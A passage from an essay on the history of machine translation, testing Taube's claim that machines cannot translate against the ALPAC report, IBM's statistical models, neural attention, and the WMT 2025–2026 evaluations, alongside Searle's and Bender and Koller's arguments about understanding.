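Carroll's results count slightly against Taube's claim that machines could not translate at all. The machine translations scored near the middle of the scale, so systems with no understanding of Russian still conveyed part of the meaning.

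The report comes closest to Taube's position where the committee quotes Victor Yngve of MIT. Yngve wrote that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that a machine would translate adequately only when it could "understand" the text. Taube had treated this difficulty as proof that machine translation was impossible, but Yngve treated it as a research problem and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

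The ALPAC report names neither Taube nor Bar-Hillel, although it uses Bar-Hillel's phrase "fully automatic high-quality", and neither man is on its list of witnesses. However, one ALPAC member, Oettinger, had cited Taube's book in *The State of the Art of Automatic Language Translation* (1963) when complaining of the "blatant press agentry" that had marred the field from the start. In the same article, he agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

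This is poor evidence that Taube influenced the committee. Oettinger cited him on publicity, not on meaning, and had his own reasons for doubt. More than ten years earlier, he had proposed an automatic dictionary for scientists and found that typing a text into the machine cost more per word than processing it. His short-term remedy was to train more bilingual specialists, and he wanted serious study of machine-aided translation. Both ideas reappear in the committee's report, and neither depends on Taube's theory.

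### Objections and the effect on funding

Hutchins accepts that the committee was right about the poor quality of machine translation, but faults it for considering only the US government's need for Russian science and ignoring commerce and other languages. He also thinks it was unfair to compare the output of the four systems, two of them still prototypes, with the more readable sentences of the 1954 demonstration, which the team had selected in advance. That objection seems only half right. The comparison would be unfair as a measure of progress, but the committee used it to show, correctly, that the early demonstrations had been "deceptively encouraging".

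Josselson collected objections from others. Friedrich Krollmann, who directed the Mannheim agency that the committee had praised, complained that the committee had judged machine translation on output from 1964 and given the subject six pages out of 124. A Soviet journal commented that the findings might suit American conditions but not Soviet ones. Zbigniew Pankowicz, of Griffiss Air Force Base in New York, accused the committee of hostility and of concealing data favourable to machines. The linguist Winfred Lehmann, who had been a witness, remarked that doctors would not abandon the heart pump because the first one failed. Most of these critics had a professional stake in the field. Their best point was that the machines of 1964 were weak evidence about later ones. This is a stronger objection to Taube, whose conclusion covered every future machine, than to the committee, which had made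 a forecast.

The report's effect in the United States was severe. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, found only a few American projects left and thought the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". According to Kay, for almost ten years anyone seeking money for work on language and computers could expect a quick refusal, however sound the proposal. He added that the government acted on none of the positive recommendations. The committee had wanted to move the money to basic research and translators' aids, but most of the research money disappeared.

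The decline had begun earlier, however. Hutchins points out that Georgetown's project received no funding after 1963, and that projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had also ended before the report appeared. Work continued at Wayne State until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

### The feasibility study of 1971

The Air Force had not quite given up on FAHQT, and in 1971 the University of Texas completed a feasibility study of it. The study found "high quality" hard to specify because it seemed to have no absolute definition.

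Bar-Hillel contributed to the study and now argued that quality depends on the user and the situation. The same translation of an article might satisfy a chemist looking for one result but be useless to someone preparing the article for publication. In 1960 he had used a single standard, the average qualified translator. On his new view, a machine could produce high-quality translations for some readers before it could for others. Taube's argument does not allow for this adjustment, because it does not depend on who reads the translation or why.

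## Statistical and neural translation as tests of the argument, 1988–2026

For about twenty years after the ALPAC report, most machine translation researchers went on writing rules by hand. In 1988 a group at IBM presented a system that learned to translate from the Canadian Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates that human translators produce in English and French. Christine Mitchell, in *Whether Something Works*, reports that the group granted the "intuitive appeal" of the idea that a translator first understands the French and then expresses its meaning in English. Their system instead worked from probabilities alone, so the research it began is a good test of Taube's claim that machines cannot translate because translation depends on meaning.

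### IBM's equation

For a source sentence s, the method looks for the target sentence t that is most probable given s. By Bayes' theorem,

P(t | s) = P(t) × P(s | t) / P(s).

P(s) is the same for every candidate translation, so the machine only has to find the t that maximizes P(t) × P(s | t). The language model, P(t), is the probability of the sentence in the target language, estimated from text in that language alone. The translation model, P(s | t), is the probability of the source sentence given that translation, estimated from sentences paired with their translations. The group pictured English passing through a noisy channel and coming out as French, which is close to Weaver's idea that a Russian article is really an English one in code.

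Suppose the machine is translating "The box was in the pen" into French. The figures below are invented. The two candidate translations differ only in their word for "pen", so the translation model's column gives only the probability that each French word translates into English as "pen".

| Candidate | P(t) | P(s \| t) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| La boîte était dans le stylo | 10⁻¹² | 0.8 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ |
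| La boîte était dans l'enclos | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻¹² |

The translation model scores *stylo*, the writing tool, higher than *enclos* because *enclos* is often translated into English as "enclosure" or "paddock". But the language model rates a box in an enclosure as twenty times more likely than a box in a writing tool, so the combined score for *enclos* is 7.5 times that for *stylo*. The machine is given no information about the size of anything. Bar-Hillel was right that none of the story's sentences state the relative sizes of boxes and pens, but those sizes affect what people write, and a machine can learn the effect from enough text.

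Early language models could not do this, because they estimated the probability of each word from only the one or two words before it. In the first candidate, the two words before *stylo* are *dans le*, so *boîte* has no effect on the estimate for *stylo*. The model would therefore have the same preference for "The ink was in the pen", and would get one of the two sentences wrong. Using more of the preceding words didn't help much, because most sequences of six or seven words never occur in the training text, so there are no counts to base an estimate on. Later statistical systems translated short phrases as units, but they still used only a few words at a time.

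The translation model learned its probabilities without a dictionary. At the start of training, every French word was equally probable as a translation of "starred". As the program went through the sentence pairs repeatedly, French words that often appeared opposite "starred" became more probable and the others less. By the end, it connected "starred" to four French words, *marquées de un astérisque*. Another pair in the Hansard matched the twelve words of "I now have the answer and will give it to the House" with the seven of *je donnerai la réponse à la Chambre*. The group remarked that translations this free were more the rule than the exception in their data.

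The first results were modest, with the group judging a little under half of 73 test sentences acceptable in 1990. At a conference in Montreal in 1992, researchers staged a mock medieval disputation over the method, which one speaker called "pixie dust". Yorick Wilks, a critic, compared IBM to the traveller in the folk tale who offers to make soup from a stone and keeps borrowing ingredients. He expected the group to need linguistic insights eventually, and he was partly right. By then their system was already rearranging sentences to make the French and English more alike, for instance by undoing the inverted word order of questions. The group kept only the rules that improved the output.

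Christine Mitchell argues that statistical translation also owed its success to people. Its developers expected readers to learn to accept "crummy" output, and evaluations at the time compared machines with other machines instead of with human translators. This is a good reason not to treat the early statistical systems as refuting Taube. They beat other systems, but ALPAC had already shown that a machine could convey part of a text's meaning.

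### Learned vectors and attention

Neural translation, which began replacing the statistical method in Google Translate in 2016, removed the limit of a few words. The network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These numbers start out random. Training adjusts them, and words that people use in similar ways usually end up with similar vectors.

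The vector for "pen" is the same for the writing tool and the enclosure until the network adjusts it for context. It does this with attention, a technique introduced for translation in 2014. The network scores how relevant every other word is to "pen", turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and replaces the vector for "pen" with a weighted average of the words' vectors.

A toy version with two numbers per word shows the effect. The first number stands for writing and the second for enclosures, although the numbers in a real network have no such labels. "Pen" starts at (0.7, 0.3), "pig" is (0, 1) and "ink" is (1, 0), and attention puts a weight of 0.6 on "pen" itself and 0.4 on the other word. Next to "pig", the vector for "pen" becomes (0.42, 0.58), which is closer to the enclosure meaning. Next to "ink", it becomes (0.82, 0.18). A real network repeats this step dozens of times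 and over the whole passage. It also encodes the position of each word, so it can tell "The pen was in the inkstand" from "The inkstand was in the pen", a pair Bar-Hillel had used to show that methods that ignore word order fail.

To train the network, a program gives it a sentence that a person has translated and has it predict the translation one word at a time. If the human translator wrote *enclos* and the network gave that word a probability of 0.2, the program adjusts every weight slightly to raise that probability. It does this for many millions of sentences. Nobody writes down the senses of "pen" or the conditions for choosing between them. The network is plausibly a learning machine of the kind that Bar-Hillel did not rule out in 1960.

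Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting ordinary text, need even less preparation. An entry from the University of Amsterdam to the 2026 evaluation of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual comparison of systems, relied entirely on general-purpose models. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They asked a model for a translation, then asked it seven more times to translate the text again "to make it better". Using a second prompt, they had a model compare the eight versions in pairs, each pair in both orders, and kept the version with the most wins. They did this with two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and then chose between the two winners. In their prompts, they named the two languages and asked for accuracy and naturalness, but supplied no grammar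 or dictionary. The entry was among the six strongest that year.

Developers still use hand-written rules where translated text is scarce. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a system for Northern Sámi and English built from dictionaries and translation rules, and another that uses a dictionary to help with Belarusian.

### Human parity in 2018

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its neural system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored single sentences without knowing which were machine translations, and their scores for the machine's output and for professional translations did not differ significantly.

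Two studies undermined the claim within the year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The translators preferred the human version more strongly when they saw whole articles. A test on single sentences cannot reveal that a machine has translated one name in two different ways or misidentified who "he" is. Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which made them easier to translate. On text originally written in Chinese, the machine's translations were clearly worse than the human ones.

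In November 2018 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in the *New York Times* that machines lacked any grasp of meaning. Her best example, quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, is Google Translate's rendering of "I put the pig in the pen" as *Je mets le cochon dans le stylo*, where *stylo* means a writing pen. This is a worse failure than the one Bar-Hillel had predicted, because the word "pig" is a clue to which kind of pen is meant. The example fairly represented a widely used system in 2018, but it is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

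### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 WMT evaluation avoided most of the parity study's flaws. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, collected recent texts originally written in the source language, picked the hardest news, speech and social media documents, and gave the systems whole documents. For most of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. They scored human translations the same way.

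| Language pair | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 |

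Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the annotators and systems differed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and in 10 of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The human translation was in the top group for 6 of the 15 pairs that had one. Bar-Hillel's standard for fully automatic high-quality translation was the work of the average qualified translator, so on this evidence machines had met it for several languages.

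The human translators were professionals, but their work had not gone through the checks that a published book or a sworn translation gets. The annotators may also have missed many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a stricter protocol in which highly skilled translators found 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, plus many more. WMT's annotators had caught only 21 per cent of the errors found under the stricter protocol. Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, but a text can evidently get a high WMT score without being nearly faultless.

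One researcher re-marked 40 documents translated from English to Serbian and also noted unusually idiomatic passages, which departed from the English wording but kept the full meaning. Such passages made up about 4 per cent of the human translation, about 3.5 per cent of Gemini's and nearly 6 per cent of a middling system's. Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator.

Translations into some languages were much worse. Kocmi and colleagues call the Maasai translations "largely unusable", and the systems often produced Swahili instead. The human translation also scored under 10, so the test was probably flawed as well. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, many systems produced formal standard Arabic, and several scored below 5.

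Literary texts got the highest scores. For English to Russian, the best system averaged 94.8 on fiction and 77.0 on speech, where it worked from faulty automatic transcripts. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, which the organizers had not selected for difficulty. They warn that an annotator who looks for errors may give a high score to a translation that is technically correct but loses the author's voice.

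The 2026 results look better for human translators. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) analysed scores for 16 language pairs and found that human translation from scratch ranked first among 44 systems. Post-editing, the partnership that Bar-Hillel had favoured, came second or eighth, depending on whether they averaged over documents or passages. But the systems were not all scored on the same texts, and human translations existed for only six of the pairs. These included Japanese, Estonian and Icelandic, where people had also led in 2025, so the choice of languages may explain part of the human lead. The test was also harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes a popular 2024 test set as mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 one.

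Kanojia and colleagues also found a modern example of the smooth but wrong output that Bar-Hillel had feared. They used automatic quality measures to help pick the best of up to 26 machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases the chosen translation was in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. The measures were at fault, not the best translation systems, but developers often train their systems on such measures.

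None of these scores isolates lexical ambiguity. In 2026 the annotators classified more than half a million errors as minor or major, but not by type. The best-known test for lexical ambiguity is DiBiMT, which Campolungo and colleagues published in 2022. Each English sentence contains one ambiguous noun or verb, and the test checks whether the translation into Chinese, German, Italian, Russian or Spanish has the right sense. The systems of the time often failed and tended to choose a word's more common senses. In 2023 Iyer, Chen and Birch reported that language models, with suitable examples or extra training, matched or beat leading translation systems on such sentences in four of the five languages. Those models were much weaker than the ones of 2026. Bar-Hillel's own sentence is no longer much of a test, because it has been in print with the correct answer since 1960 and is probably in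 language models' training data.

### Taube's premises after neural translation

Taube's premise that a machine can carry out only formal procedures is still true in the broad sense of "formal", which covers anything a computer can run. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, which the computer performs the same way whatever the numbers mean.

He also held that a machine can translate only if both languages are reduced to formal elements, and that nobody can reduce them. Neural translation makes it hard to hold both claims, and the argument fails whether or not the network's weights count as such a reduction. If they do, the reduction is possible after all. If they don't, because nobody can read a rule for "pen" off them, then the machine translates without a reduction.

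The one-to-one match between elements holds up less well. IBM's system already connected one English word with four French ones. The Amsterdam entry produced sixteen versions of every text, eight from each model, and chose among them, which would make no sense if each element of the source had a single counterpart.

Taube's conclusion that machines cannot translate is false for the major languages by any test of the translations themselves. It was still close to true for Maasai in 2025, but his argument cannot explain the difference, because nothing in it implies that Maasai is harder to formalize than Czech. The amount of available text is a much better explanation.

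### Translation without understanding

Taube's best defence is that good output does not show that a machine grasps meaning. The philosopher John Searle gave the classic argument for this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for choosing which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. The rules are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to make a computer understand anything, because the computer also just follows rules about the shapes of symbols. Wilks borrowed the idea in 1992 when he called IBM's system a "French Room".

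The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language, and argued that a system trained only on words has no way to learn it. In their example, an octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate one of them. It does well with small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus, which has never encountered a stick or a bear, cannot help.

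Both arguments are about understanding, while Taube's claim was about whether machines could translate. Searle's argument assumes that the output is perfect, so it cannot support that claim even if it is sound. Bender and Koller's comes closer, since they expect a system without meaning to fail in unfamiliar situations. But a translator would only have to put the request for help with the bear into French, not answer it. Their argument also covers only systems that learn from words alone, and some current models train on images and sound too.

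If translation requires understanding by definition, then machines only produce what looks like translation. But under that definition, "machines cannot translate" no longer predicts anything about their output. Taube needed that prediction because he was advising the government not to pay for research, and an agency that wants to read Russian physics needs accurate English, whether or not the machine understands the physics. The definition does have some merit, since the people who translated the Hansard understood it and IBM's machine was in a sense reusing their understanding.

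### Vectors and the continuum of meaning

The success of neural translation is some evidence for Taube's view that meaning does not come in separate units. The rule-based systems of his day assumed that it did, with a code for each sense of a word, and they worked badly. A neural network represents "pen" with a vector that shifts by degrees as the context changes, rather than with a fixed list of senses. The vector for "grey" depends largely on its relations to those for "brown", "white" and other words that could replace it. This is close to the "penumbra" that Taube saw around "this stone is grey".

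Word vectors give Taube's argument only limited support. A vector records how people use words, while Taube held that meaning belongs first to experience. The numbers in a vector are also not strictly continuous, since a computer stores each one to a fixed number of digits. And good engineering is weak evidence about the nature of meaning, because graded numbers might be a convenient way to handle a very large number of separate senses.

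Even if Taube was right that meaning is continuous, he was wrong to conclude that a formal procedure could not handle it well enough to translate. Neural networks approximate graded differences in meaning with numbers, well enough for most news articles. The approximation may be less good for fiction and poetry, which depend more on words' associations, which Taube accused logicians of leaving out. WMT's literary scores don't settle this, because annotators who mark errors have no way to record lost associations.
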